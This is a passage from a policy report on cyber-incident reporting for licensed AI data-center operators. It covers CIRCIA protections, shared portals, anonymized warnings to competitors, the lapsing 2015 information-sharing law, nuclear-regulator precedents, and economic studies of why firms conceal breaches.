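The license could also set shorter deadlines than CIRCIA does. The U.S. Code forbids CISA to require a report sooner than 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, but that limit applies only to CISA. A separate law could let the licensing authority require a call within an hour.

Agreement on a single definition looks much less likely. The model definition in the 2023 DHS report covers incidents that "could reasonably lead to" serious harm. CIRCIA does not cover potential harm, so CISA could not adopt its own department's model in full. The effort to reconcile the rules has also slowed. DHS prepared its report with input from the leaders of 33 departments and agencies (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*). But GAO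 found that by May 2026 DHS had not reported on the status of any of its eight recommendations. A forum of regulators that had discussed the problem had been inactive since late 2024. The White House promised in March 2026 to streamline cyber regulations but had not published a plan by July.

An AI system could turn one set of facts into five forms. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance has made it less important than ever to fix these inefficiencies. But AI could not make the agencies' definitions agree, and someone would still have to decide whether each definition applied. An operator might also hesitate to give details of a live attack to an AI agent running on the compromised network.

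### One portal or a phone call

In 2023, DHS recommended assessing a single website for all reports, according to Industrial Cyber's *DHS proposes harmonizing cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure entities*. It also asked Congress to remove legal barriers and provide authority and money, The Record's *DHS floats single cyber incident reporting portal* reported.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could file one notice to meet its reporting duties under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the data-protection rules. The laws would mostly keep their own definitions and deadlines, so a company would still have to work out which laws applied and when each report was due. The proposal does not appear to cover serious-incident reports under the AI Act, so a developer whose model weights were stolen might still have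 to report separately to the AI Office.

The American electric grid already has a more modest version. Utilities can file the reports that NERC's standard requires on the Department of Energy's emergency form, an arrangement Ampyx Cyber calls "a small working example" of one form serving two regimes. CISA's online form could become another, though Mascellino notes that CISA has not said whether it will use the form for CIRCIA. The form's latest version uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, which makes reports easier to compare.

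A portal saves work and produces tidy records, but it is a poor way to ask for help. The operator can't get a question answered by a web form or be sure that anyone will read the report at 4 a.m. An intruder might also be watching the computer the operator uses to fill in the form. A portal would collect sensitive details in one place, as speakers at CISA's town halls feared CIRCIA would.

Phone calls are quick and allow questions, but a frightened manager may leave things out, and calling four agencies could take an hour. Phone reporting would be unworkable for the hundreds of thousands of companies that CIRCIA might cover, but it should be manageable for the few that would hold a compute license, provided they had to call only one number.

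An operator could call the licensing authority's duty officer, who would add the FBI and CISA to the call. A small authority that couldn't staff a desk around the clock could pay CISA to take its calls. The operator would then submit a written report through a shared portal, which would send each agency only the parts it needed. CISA would get the malware and the attacker's methods, Commerce would get the serial numbers of missing accelerators, and the detailed network plans would stay with the licensing authority.

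## How can other operators be warned without exposing the victim?

With only a handful of licensed operators, anyone who knows which company uses which equipment could often guess the victim even if the warning leaves out its name. The best approach is probably for CISA to send the warning to a wide audience in its own name, giving the technical signs of the attack without mentioning a licensed AI facility. Federal law protects reports to CISA fairly well from lawyers, journalists and regulators, but reports to a new licensing authority would need their own protections.

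### What a useful warning gives away

Suppose an operator finds that an intruder got in through the chips that let staff restart one brand of server remotely. A useful warning to other operators would name the brand, describe the flaw, give the internet address the intruder used and explain how to block the intruder. It would also have to go out within hours or days, because the intruder may be trying the same thing elsewhere. A general warning to "watch for unusual activity" would not expose the victim, but it would be almost useless to other operators.

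Each of those details could hurt someone. Competitors and customers can use the brand to guess who the victim is. Other attackers learn which flaw to try, and every user of the servers is exposed until the maker issues a fix. The intruder learns from the address that somebody has noticed him, and he can then erase his tracks or switch to a second way in. Hiding the victim's name will not prevent this, because he already knows whom he attacked.

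Fear of exposure also affects what operators report. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office relayed experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A license could compel a report, but an operator that expected its report to be quoted in a newspaper or a lawsuit could still make it as vague as the rules allowed.

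### How CIRCIA would protect a report

When CISA receives a report under CIRCIA, it must immediately check whether the incident is connected to a continuing threat or a security weakness. Where it can, it must then use the report to develop technical signs of the threat and defensive advice, and quickly send them to the people who could use them, without identifying the victim. The U.S. Code sets no deadline in hours for sending them. CISA's director must also write principles for when and how to share information about newly found weaknesses, consistent with common industry practice. Industry practice is usually to give the maker time to prepare a fix before the public hears about the flaw.

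CISA has to anonymize the victim only when it shares information outside the federal government, so an FBI agent or a Commerce Department official could still see the name.

The report itself would have several legal protections:

- Nobody could obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act or similar state and local laws.
- The company would not lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection by submitting it.
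- Nobody could sue the company merely for submitting it, or use it as evidence. The same goes for drafts and messages that the company created only to prepare the report.
- Federal agencies could use it only for listed purposes. These include cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident.
- Regulators generally could not use it to take action against the company, although they could draw on it when writing general cybersecurity rules.

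These rules protect the report but not the facts in it. A tenant suing an operator for losing its model could not demand the CIRCIA report, but it could still demand the access logs and question the engineers, because that evidence would exist without the report. CIRCIA would therefore only partly reassure an operator that wants to keep a breach out of court altogether.

Someone could also steal the reports from the government. CIRCIA requires CISA to protect them to at least the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, the middle of three levels. That may be too low for a file describing unrepaired weaknesses at every major AI data center. The law allows CISA to use the highest level instead.

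A licensing law would need its own version of these protections, because CIRCIA protects reports that companies send to CISA. Without them, if a journalist asked the licensing authority for its copy of a report, the authority would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information, and might have to defend each refusal in court. Stricter protections in the licensing law would remain in force after the authority passed a report to CISA, since CIRCIA requires CISA to honor them.

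### Protection for voluntary reports

Private data centers can already report to CISA voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program can keep what they submit from public disclosure. Under the 2002 law behind the program, a company attaches a statement asking for protection, and the information becomes exempt from public-records law. The exemption also covers the company's identity, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024). The law also limits the use of the information in civil lawsuits and makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose it without authorization. The government may still issue warnings based on the information, but must protect the source.

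This program would not suit reports that a license requires. It covers only information that companies submit voluntarily, and the law's definition of "voluntary" excludes material submitted as a basis for licensing decisions. The program might therefore protect an operator's voluntary report of a near miss, but not a theft report required by its license.

### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

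Operators could also warn each other directly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which are signs of an attack, and "defensive measures", which are ways of stopping one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives a malicious website and a newly identified technique as examples of indicators.

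A company must remove personal information from what it shares. In return, nobody can sue it for sharing in line with the law, the information is exempt from public-records requests, and governments generally can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. The law also protects the company from antitrust claims. This matters when there are few operators, because regular talks among eight competitors about their equipment and suppliers could look like collusion. The operators still may not fix prices or exchange customer lists.

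The law has four limits that matter for a license:

- It creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one. An operator could receive precise instructions for finding an intruder and ignore them. A license could require it to check its systems within a day and confirm that it had done so.
- It leaves contracts alone. If an operator had promised a tenant to keep all incidents secret, warning others might break that promise. A license should require contracts that allow anonymized warnings.
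- It does not let the government refuse warnings to companies that share nothing in return, so some operators could benefit from others' reports without contributing.
- It does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks.

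The law's greatest current weakness is that it keeps expiring. It first lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that it lapsed again after January 30, 2026. President Trump signed the next extension on February 3. In September, a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

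During a lapse, companies may still share information, but without the law's protections. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that information shared before the law expired stays protected. The February extension was retroactive to September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so it may have protected companies that kept sharing during the first lapse, though they could not have known that at the time.

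Congress may well extend the law again before December 11. According to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, the most likely way to avoid a shutdown that day is another stopgap bill lasting until February or March, and earlier stopgaps also extended the law. A longer renewal is harder. According to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the law for 10 years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it includes new limits on officials who press social media companies to restrict speech. Starks adds that a change in the committee's leadership could alter the law's prospects in 2027.

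It is hard to say how much the uncertainty has hurt sharing. The Congressional Research Service warns that if the law expires, companies may become less willing to share threat information, and the exchange could even collapse. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel said he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. The two lapses, of six weeks and a few days, were also too short to test this well, since established members of a sharing group had every reason to expect Congress to restore the law. AI operators would mostly be newcomers, so the uncertainty could affect them more than Daniel's current members.

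A licensing system could avoid much of this problem. If operators reported to the government under a separate law and the government issued the warnings, neither step would depend on the 2015 law, though direct exchanges between operators still would.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does it

CIRCIA directs CISA to share the method of attack without identifying the victim, whereas the NRC often names the plant and withholds the details.

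The NRC regularly posts event reports on its website with the plant's name, the time and a short account of what happened. Most concern equipment faults and other safety matters. For security events, it withholds details that would help an attacker. After a security inspection, it discloses in a public cover letter which plant was inspected and whether inspectors found a problem, but not what the problem was. It also sends Congress an annual report on its security inspections and publishes a version without the sensitive parts.

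Much of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withholds is Safeguards Information, such as guards' orders, the layout of alarms and weaknesses that a licensee has not yet fixed. People can see this information only if they need it for their work and have passed a background check, which normally includes an FBI fingerprint check. They don't need a security clearance, which can take months to get. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to civil or criminal penalties. After a licensee fixes a weakness, the NRC can consider releasing the details, but it takes into account how this could affect other sites with similar systems.

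The NRC can publish general lessons in public notices, send sensitive advisories only to licensees, and telephone sites in an emergency. Licensees must report an armed attack to the NRC within 15 minutes, partly so that it can warn other sites in case the attackers plan to strike several at once. Nobody would try to hide the victim's identity then. The same should apply to AI facilities, because guards need to know quickly where an attack is happening and reporters would find out anyway.

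Naming the site would do more harm after a quiet intrusion at an AI facility than after an incident at a nuclear plant. An AI operator's tenants might move to a competitor within months, whereas a nuclear plant's customers seldom switch electricity suppliers because of a faulty alarm. News that a particular AI facility had an unspecified weakness could also attract attackers to it. The NRC's way of restricting details would be easier to copy. An AI authority could create a similar category of restricted information for facility defenses and give several engineers at each operator access in advance, so that nobody had to wait for a background check during an attack.

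### Sharing centers and the Traffic Light Protocol

Many industries, including electric utilities, have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). A member reports an attack to the center's analysts, who can remove identifying details, add what they know from other sources and pass the result to the other members. Some centers let members submit information anonymously. The federal government has encouraged industries to set up ISACs since 1998.

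NERC runs the electric grid's information-sharing center and also enforces the grid's security standards. It keeps the center's staff separate from its enforcement staff so that utilities can ask for help without reporting themselves for a violation. A licensing authority would need a similar separation if it ran a sharing center. It could still use mandatory reports to check compliance, but information that operators volunteered to the center would stay there.

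ISACs and government agencies mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains. Its labels tell recipients how far they may pass a warning:

| Label | Who may receive the warning | What this would mean for an AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals in the meeting or on the call | The security chief can't tell the engineers |
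| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | Engineers can act, but tenants hear nothing |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need to know | The operator can also tell its tenants |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public | Other data-center companies can see it |
| Clear | Anyone | The operator can publish it |

Red protects the victim most, but often prevents the recipient from fixing anything. Amber would usually suit a warning about a flaw in accelerators or servers, because tenants might have to change passwords or check their models for tampering. The sender could start with Amber+Strict while the maker prepared a fix, then relax the label once it was ready.

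Traffic Light Protocol labels have no legal force of their own. A member that leaks an Amber warning may lose the group's trust or its place in the group, though a license condition could also make the leak punishable. The protocol does nothing to hide the victim's identity from the recipients, who in a small industry are the people most likely to work it out.

### Channels for AI companies

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats. It is unclear whether the center has begun work. In July 2026 the White House announced a different group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House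 Says* (2026).

CISA's role in these plans is uncertain. The agency was absent from the White House task force, and experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result, Geller (2026) reported that November in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*. A report described by Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* urged the government to expand CISA's role by making AI a critical-infrastructure sector of its own, with the agency in charge of protecting models and data centers.

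The leading developers have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier AI. Several of these companies run very large data centers. The Forum publishes little about individual exchanges, so outsiders can't tell whether a member would inform the others if someone stole its model weights. The agreement also doesn't cover data-center operators outside the Forum, which may use the same equipment and face the same attackers.

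### Eight operators and three suspects

Suppose that eight companies hold compute licenses. The licensing authority warns all of them that an intruder has exploited a flaw in one brand of server to attack a licensee. The trade press has already named the only three licensees that bought those servers. Although the warning names no company, an outsider who knows nothing else can now infer that each of the three has a one-in-three chance of being the victim.

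Competitors can infer more about who the victim is. If the two other users of the servers are sure that nobody broke into their own facilities, each can narrow the victim down to two companies. If they tell each other this, they can identify the victim.

Other details narrow the field. An outage at one of the three in the previous week would make it the obvious candidate. Among eight companies, three yes-or-no clues can identify the victim if each one halves the number of candidates. The clues might be that the victim uses a certain brand, rents space to outside tenants and has a site in Texas. Among the 316,244 entities that CISA expected its rule to cover, it would take about 18 such clues. Removing the name may therefore be enough to protect a typical company that reports under CIRCIA, but not a licensed AI operator.

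The table applies different remedies to the same case. It assumes that 57 companies outside the licensing system also use the servers, and that an outsider has no other information.

| How the warning goes out | How strongly an outsider would suspect each of the three | What the other two could do |
|---|---|---|
| The authority names the servers at once | 1 in 3 | Check and protect them immediately |
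| The authority waits 30 days, then names them | 1 in 3, after 30 days | Nothing for a month |
| The authority sends only the intruder's address | 1 in 8 | Search for the intruder, but not fix the flaw |
| The authority tells vetted staff at the three companies only | No suspicion unless someone leaks; 1 in 2 for each of the other two users | Check and protect them immediately |
| CISA warns everyone who uses the servers, without mentioning AI | 1 in 60 | Check and protect them immediately |

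**Delaying** the warning may make it harder to connect with last week's outage, but a month later the victim will still be one of the same three companies that own the servers. Delay is more useful for giving the victim time to remove the intruder and the maker time to write a fix, though the other two operators remain exposed in the meantime. If the intruder needed 10 days to break into each new facility, a 30-day delay would give him time to reach both. F5's customers were in a similar position when they waited more than two months to hear that someone had stolen source code for its products. A short delay, perhaps a day or two, makes sense when the victim is about to cut off the intruder, but the authority should set an end date.

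**Technical signs** can be shared quickly and can be very precise. The automated system that the Department of Homeland Security built for the 2015 law sends indicators to participants' security equipment, so no one has to read a report first. But intruders can change an internet address in minutes, and careful spies may use a different one for each victim. Other operators would then search for an address that had never contacted them, and an intruder who saw the warning would know which victim had found him. A description of the intruder's behavior, such as logging in to management chips at night with a vendor's account, would stay useful for longer but reveal more about the victim's systems.

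**Vetted recipients** can receive full details, including an unfixed flaw that would be dangerous to publish. This is the best remedy for keeping the weakness from other attackers, but it hides the victim poorly because the recipients work for its closest competitors. The authority could forbid them to use a warning commercially, though a salesperson's hint to a nervous tenant would be very hard to trace.

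**A warning in the government's own name** hides the victim best, provided that readers can't tell where the information came from. CISA would therefore be a better publisher than the licensing authority. Everyone would know that the authority hears mainly from eight companies, whereas CISA also hears from foreign governments, researchers, manufacturers and thousands of other businesses. If only half of CISA's warnings about such equipment came from break-ins at organizations using it, the apparent chance that any given company was the victim would fall again, from 1 in 60 to 1 in 120.

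This approach has two practical problems. First, CISA has less capacity than it used to. Ropes & Gray's *On the Sixth Day of Data* (2025) describes layoffs, resignations and transfers of staff to immigration enforcement, and Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was sending fewer alerts. Second, it works only for equipment that many companies use. If only three operators own the flawed accelerator, a CISA alert still leaves only three possible victims. The manufacturer may then be the best messenger, because it can send its customers a fix and, if true, say that it found the flaw in a security review. Neither the manufacturer nor the government should invent a source, since operators who found out would trust later warnings less.

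For most intrusions, the methods work best in combination. The operator would report to the licensing authority within an hour, as its license required, and the authority would pass the technical details to CISA. CISA would draft the warning and give the victim perhaps two hours to point out identifying details. The victim could suggest changes but not block the warning. The same day, CISA would send the technical signs of the intrusion and a temporary defense to all users of the equipment, and the full description of the flaw to a few vetted engineers at the most exposed companies. No existing rule requires the two-hour review, which is a judgment, but it would catch identifying details that an outsider might miss, such as a file name containing the victim's initials.

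Sometimes the authority should warn other operators even if they will certainly identify the victim. If only two companies use a type of accelerator and attackers are stealing model weights through it, the second company needs to be warned. The warning would harm the first company's reputation, but a second theft would do more harm. The authority could at least tell the victim before sending the warning, so that the victim can speak to its tenants first.

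### Should the public eventually find out?

People disagree more about the final account of a breach than about the first warning. Investor advocates, who supported the SEC's disclosure rule, want the final account published. So do many security researchers, who compare cyberattacks with plane crashes and want equally thorough public investigations. Supporters of publication argue that customers can't choose a safer company if breaches stay secret, that outside experts often notice causes the victim missed, and that the public should be able to judge whether the regulator did its job.

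Cloud computing has a precedent for a public report that names the victim. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, published a detailed report on how hackers linked to China had read American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service the year before. The report blamed avoidable mistakes by Microsoft, which soon announced a larger security program and tied part of its executives' pay to security. A confidential report might not have put the same pressure on the company. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

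Companies and officials who protect dangerous sites are mainly the ones who argue for lasting secrecy. Banking groups have opposed the SEC's public notices partly because lawyers can exploit them, and companies at CISA's town halls worried about anyone collecting their network plans. The NRC keeps details of a site's defenses secret for as long as they could help an attacker. Replacing an alarm system or changing a building's layout can take years, so an old report may still be useful to an attacker. Intelligence agencies also want to hide how they identified an attacker.

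Publishing only statistics is a common compromise. For example, California's SB 53 requires the state to publish an anonymized annual summary of AI safety incidents from 2027. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish how often it had to demand information or issue a subpoena, also without identifying victims. Such figures can show whether reporting is increasing, but engineers can learn little from them. With only eight licensees, the figures may not be anonymous either. If a summary listed one theft of model weights and only two operators hosted frontier models, readers would suspect that one of those two was the victim.

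The authority would do better to decide separately what to release about the attack method, the site's defenses and the victim. It could publish the method and the cause once operators had fixed the flaw, since by then the information would help defenders more than attackers. It could withhold the layout of defenses for as long as the facility used them. Whether to name the victim is the hardest question, but competitors would probably guess the name long before its release, so lasting secrecy would mainly keep it from tenants and the public. A reasonable rule might require the authority to release the name after a year, unless the operator or the FBI could point to a specific danger, and to review any extension annually.

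## Do operators file the reports, and do the reports improve security?

Companies tend to hide the attacks that hurt them most, and there is little evidence that reporting breaches to an authority makes an industry safer. A different kind of law, which requires companies to tell consumers about lost personal data, has the clearest measured benefit. It seems to have cut identity theft by about 6%. A licensing authority could probably get more honest reports than most regulators do, because it could inspect every operator and threaten a penalty far larger than what a company would lose by disclosing a breach.

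### When silence pays

Suppose an operator discovers a theft that nobody else knows about, and disclosing it would cost $5 million in legal fees, lost business and staff time. An operator that cares only about money will compare this cost with the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of exposure. If exposure brings only a $1 million fine, silence costs less than reporting even when exposure is certain.

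Usually, though, exposure would also reveal the theft, so the operator would bear the $5 million cost of disclosure as well as the fine. Reporting then costs less on average than staying silent if the chance of exposure is greater than the disclosure cost divided by the sum of that cost and the fine. For a $1 million fine, the chance of exposure must be greater than five-sixths, or 83%.

The table applies the formula to other penalties. The state laws and Representative Moran's bill cover developers, not operators, so their figures only show the scale of the fines.

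| Penalty for silence | Chance of exposure above which reporting pays |
|---|---|
| $1 million, California's cap per violation | 83% |
| $3 million, New York's cap for a repeat violation | 63% |
| $60 million, the most that Moran's bill allows for 30 days' delay | 8% |
| A license suspension that costs the operator $500 million | 1% |
| The same suspension, if the authority imposes it in only one case out of 20 | 17% |

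A suspension is so expensive that even a small chance of exposure would make reporting worthwhile, provided that operators believe the authority would impose one. The cost of disclosure matters just as much. If an operator expected to lose a $200 million tenant by reporting a breach, a $60 million penalty would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of exposure reached 77%.

This calculation leaves out several reasons to report. Customers who would forgive a breach may not forgive a cover-up, the FBI may help limit the damage, and many managers will obey the law because it is the law. The calculation also treats the company as one person. A security chief who expects to lose his job over a breach may hide it from the company's own directors, even when the company would gain by reporting.

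### An economic model of reporting to authorities

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) derives the formula behind the table from a model with a regulator and two identical companies. The *Journal of Cybersecurity* published a version of the paper in 2016.

Each of the two companies in the model decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. Spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Detection tools miss some breaches, and a breach at one company can spread to the other. The regulator audits companies at random, and an audit always finds a breach if there was one. If the company did not report the breach, it pays both the penalty and the cost of disclosure.

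Reports help because the authority learns how an attack worked and tells the other company how to stop it from spreading. The chance of a breach at company 1 is:

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − γ × η × P₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the chances that a direct attack succeeds against each company, and γ measures how easily a breach spreads. η is the share of that danger that remains after the authority's advice. It equals 1 − b × (1 − ε) × t, where b is the authority's effectiveness, ε is the share of breaches that detection tools miss, and t is the share of detected breaches that company 2 reports. For example, suppose a breach spreads 80% of the time, the authority is half as effective as it could be, and the tools miss 20% of breaches. If company 2 reports everything it detects, η is 0.6 and the chance of spreading falls from 80% to 48%.

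In this model, a report protects only the other company. Without audits by the regulator, companies therefore stay silent if disclosure costs them anything. Raising the fine doesn't change this, because in the model only an audit can expose a hidden breach.

If the cost of disclosure equals the penalty, the regulator has to audit each company with a probability of at least 50%. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, and found that the regulator would need more than 40,000 audits in each period. At the same rate, a regulator overseeing eight licensed operators would need at least four audits in each period.

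Even with enough audits, mandatory reporting can leave the companies worse off. Auditors can't tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both are fined. Heavier fines also hurt honest companies, and very frequent audits can push companies to spend more on security than it is worth. Laube and Böhme concluded that mandatory reporting makes most sense when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs little, detection is good and the authority gives useful advice. They had no data on how useful such advice is, and called reporting laws "questionable" without it.

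The model counts fines as a loss to society, although the government receives the money, and this makes enforcement look worse than it is. It also treats audits as free and infallible, which makes enforcement look better than it is. A real inspector might easily miss a quiet theft of model weights. If inspectors found only half of all hidden thefts, auditing every operator would create a 50% chance of exposure. In the earlier example, that would be too low for a $1 million fine to work, but more than enough for a $60 million one.

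A reporting duty may also lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, as Laube and Böhme (2015) showed with a related model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*. The regulator's enforcement practices can shift this balance. Extra detection would be welcome at an AI facility, but inspectors would need to check prevention too.

### Free riding on other companies' warnings

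Companies that share security information can save money without becoming any safer. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each spend money on security and pass on some of what they learn. Suppose each would spend $10 million without sharing, and each now shares half its information. In the simplest version of the model, each then spends about $6.7 million and gets the equivalent of another $3.3 million from its partner, which leaves both as secure as before.

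Under other assumptions, security can improve or get worse. In one numerical example, a company that received information cut its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rose from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company was still better off, because it saved more than the added risk cost.

If the companies can choose how much to share, they share nothing. A company that shares more lets its partner spend less, and its partner then has less to offer in return. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a sharing group could charge each member for the others' losses, which would give every member a reason to help. But somebody would have to verify those losses, and it may take years to learn how much a stolen model has cost its developer.

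The model also assumes that a company gains nothing when a competitor suffers a breach. Licensed operators would compete for the same tenants, so they might have even less reason to warn one another. Even if a license required them to share warnings, they could still cut their own security budgets because they expected warnings from others, so the license would also need to set minimum security standards.

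### Evidence that companies hide serious attacks

In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compare attacks that publicly traded companies disclosed with attacks that the companies kept quiet and outsiders later discovered. They study attacks from 2010 to 2015 and measure the damage by the fall in a company's share price.

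| | Average fall in three days | Average fall in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the company disclosed | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Attacks that the company withheld | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Some of the larger fall might reflect investors' anger at the concealment. But the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen also showed that companies had withheld the more serious attacks. The researchers estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that it happened. Companies that withheld attacks tended to have weaker corporate governance, fewer analysts following them and a lower risk of lawsuits.

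The study could include only hidden attacks that later became public, and the worst may never have. It also covers a period when companies had much more freedom to decide what to tell investors than the SEC's current rule allows. Clearer reporting duties seem to change behavior. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a hidden attack when state law plainly required the company to report it than when disclosure depended more on their own judgment.

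Even companies that report may be dishonest about when they learned of the attack. Many state laws set a deadline that runs from discovery, and officials usually have no evidence of the discovery date except the company's statement. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) examined 250 material incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. They looked for executives who sold shares shortly before the stated discovery date, which could suggest they already knew of the attack.

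In 24% of the incidents, insiders made unusual share sales, averaging about $1 million, in the 10 trading days before the date the company gave for discovering the attack. Similar companies that had not been attacked showed no such increase. These incidents were more often severe ones in which the company faced a reporting deadline, and the companies tended to file near the end of the time allowed. Share sales are only indirect evidence, since some executives may have sold for unrelated reasons. But the pattern suggests that a strict deadline can lead some companies to misstate when they discovered an attack instead of reporting it sooner.

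A privately owned operator would have no public share sales to reveal that it knew of a breach earlier than it claimed, so the licensing authority would need to compare the stated discovery date with the times of alarms, repair tickets and staff messages. Starting the reporting deadline at the first alarm would also help, because an automatic record of the alarm is harder to dispute than a manager's memory of when the breach was discovered.

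*Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, describes late reporting under Europe's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as a systemic problem. One cause is that technical investigators don't produce what the legal forms ask for, so a late report is not always a dishonest one. A shorter form might therefore bring in some reports sooner than a heavier fine would.

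An authority that checked only for late or missing forms would also overlook companies that interpreted the rule narrowly, as electric utilities seem to have done with attempted attacks.

### Breach laws and identity theft

The best-known test of whether disclosure reduces harm concerns consumers. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that state laws requiring companies to notify people about lost personal data cut identity theft by 6.1% on average.

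The study tested whether identity-theft complaints fell in states that adopted a breach-notification law, compared with states that had not yet done so. This comparison was possible because states adopted the laws at different times. The data were complaints that victims in all 50 states made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped by half-year. The analysis adjusted for unemployment, income, other kinds of fraud and lasting differences between states.

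A working version of the study by Romanosky and colleagues gives a slightly smaller estimate of 5.7%, with a wide plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. Stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones. The effect may also have faded, since complaints were about 3% lower a year after a law took effect but not clearly lower after 18 months.

The effect may have been small because notices work only if somebody acts on them. According to surveys and company data the researchers cite, 44% of identity-theft victims ignored their notification letters. After a breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Some companies may also have had little to fear from the law, since Arizona and Arkansas capped the civil penalty at $10,000.

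*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a more recent study of these laws, describes their effectiveness as "far from settled".

### Applying the results to a few AI facilities

The 6% figure is a poor predictor of what a compute license would achieve. Companies send consumer notices to thousands of people, many of whom throw them away. A licensed operator would report to professionals whose job is to act on such reports, and who could warn other operators the same day. That might make each report much more useful. But a report might also do less to limit the harm from a theft, because a developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a person can cancel a stolen credit card.

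The findings on concealment probably carry over better to AI facilities. Managers there would also want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and a theft of model weights is easier to hide than a theft of customer records because no customers will notice strange charges. The operator's tenants might eventually discover the theft, but perhaps not for years.

The license's effect on theft would also be almost impossible to measure directly. If eight operators suffered four thefts in the eight years before licensing and two in the eight years after, licensing might have halved the risk, or the operators might have been lucky. Counting reported breaches wouldn't show which explanation is right, because disclosure laws reveal more breaches and so look as if they caused them. Romanosky and colleagues avoided that measure for this reason.

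An authority could instead measure the steps that ought to lead to better security:

- how long intruders go unnoticed,
- how often an outsider finds a breach before the operator reports it,
- how quickly other operators fix a flaw after a warning.

The authority could also hire testers to break into each facility without telling the operator's ordinary staff. If no report arrived, it could check whether an alarm had gone off. This would show whether the operator had missed the intrusion or had noticed it and kept quiet, which can't be determined from the audits in Laube and Böhme's model. The testers would need strict limits so that they did not damage a training run or see a tenant's weights.

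### Ways to catch and punish silence

Log audits would be the most regular check. They would work only if the logs were complete and the operator could not alter them, so the license should require the operator to send copies to storage that its administrators can't change. Inspectors should also read staff messages, because a log may show that an alarm went off but not whether anyone understood it. They could then treat an operator that missed a theft differently from one that hid it. The first might have to improve its monitoring, while the second would face a fine or a heavier penalty.

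Whistleblowers can often tell inspectors what managers knew. If 20 employees know about a hidden theft and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. With only three employees, the chance is 14%, so an operator that wanted to hide a theft would tell very few people. Lin and She found that strong internal controls, which can include whistleblower programs, made false discovery dates less likely. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers, but a compute license would also have to protect the operator's staff, including guards and outside contractors, who might be the first to see something wrong.

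The authority can easily scale fines and can impose them without shutting an operator down. Daily fines encourage an operator to report early, but they can discourage one that has already waited from reporting at all. An operator that has hidden a theft for a month and would owe $60 million if it confessed could keep hiding it and hope that inspectors never find out. The authority should therefore fine an operator much less if it confesses late than if inspectors uncover the theft.

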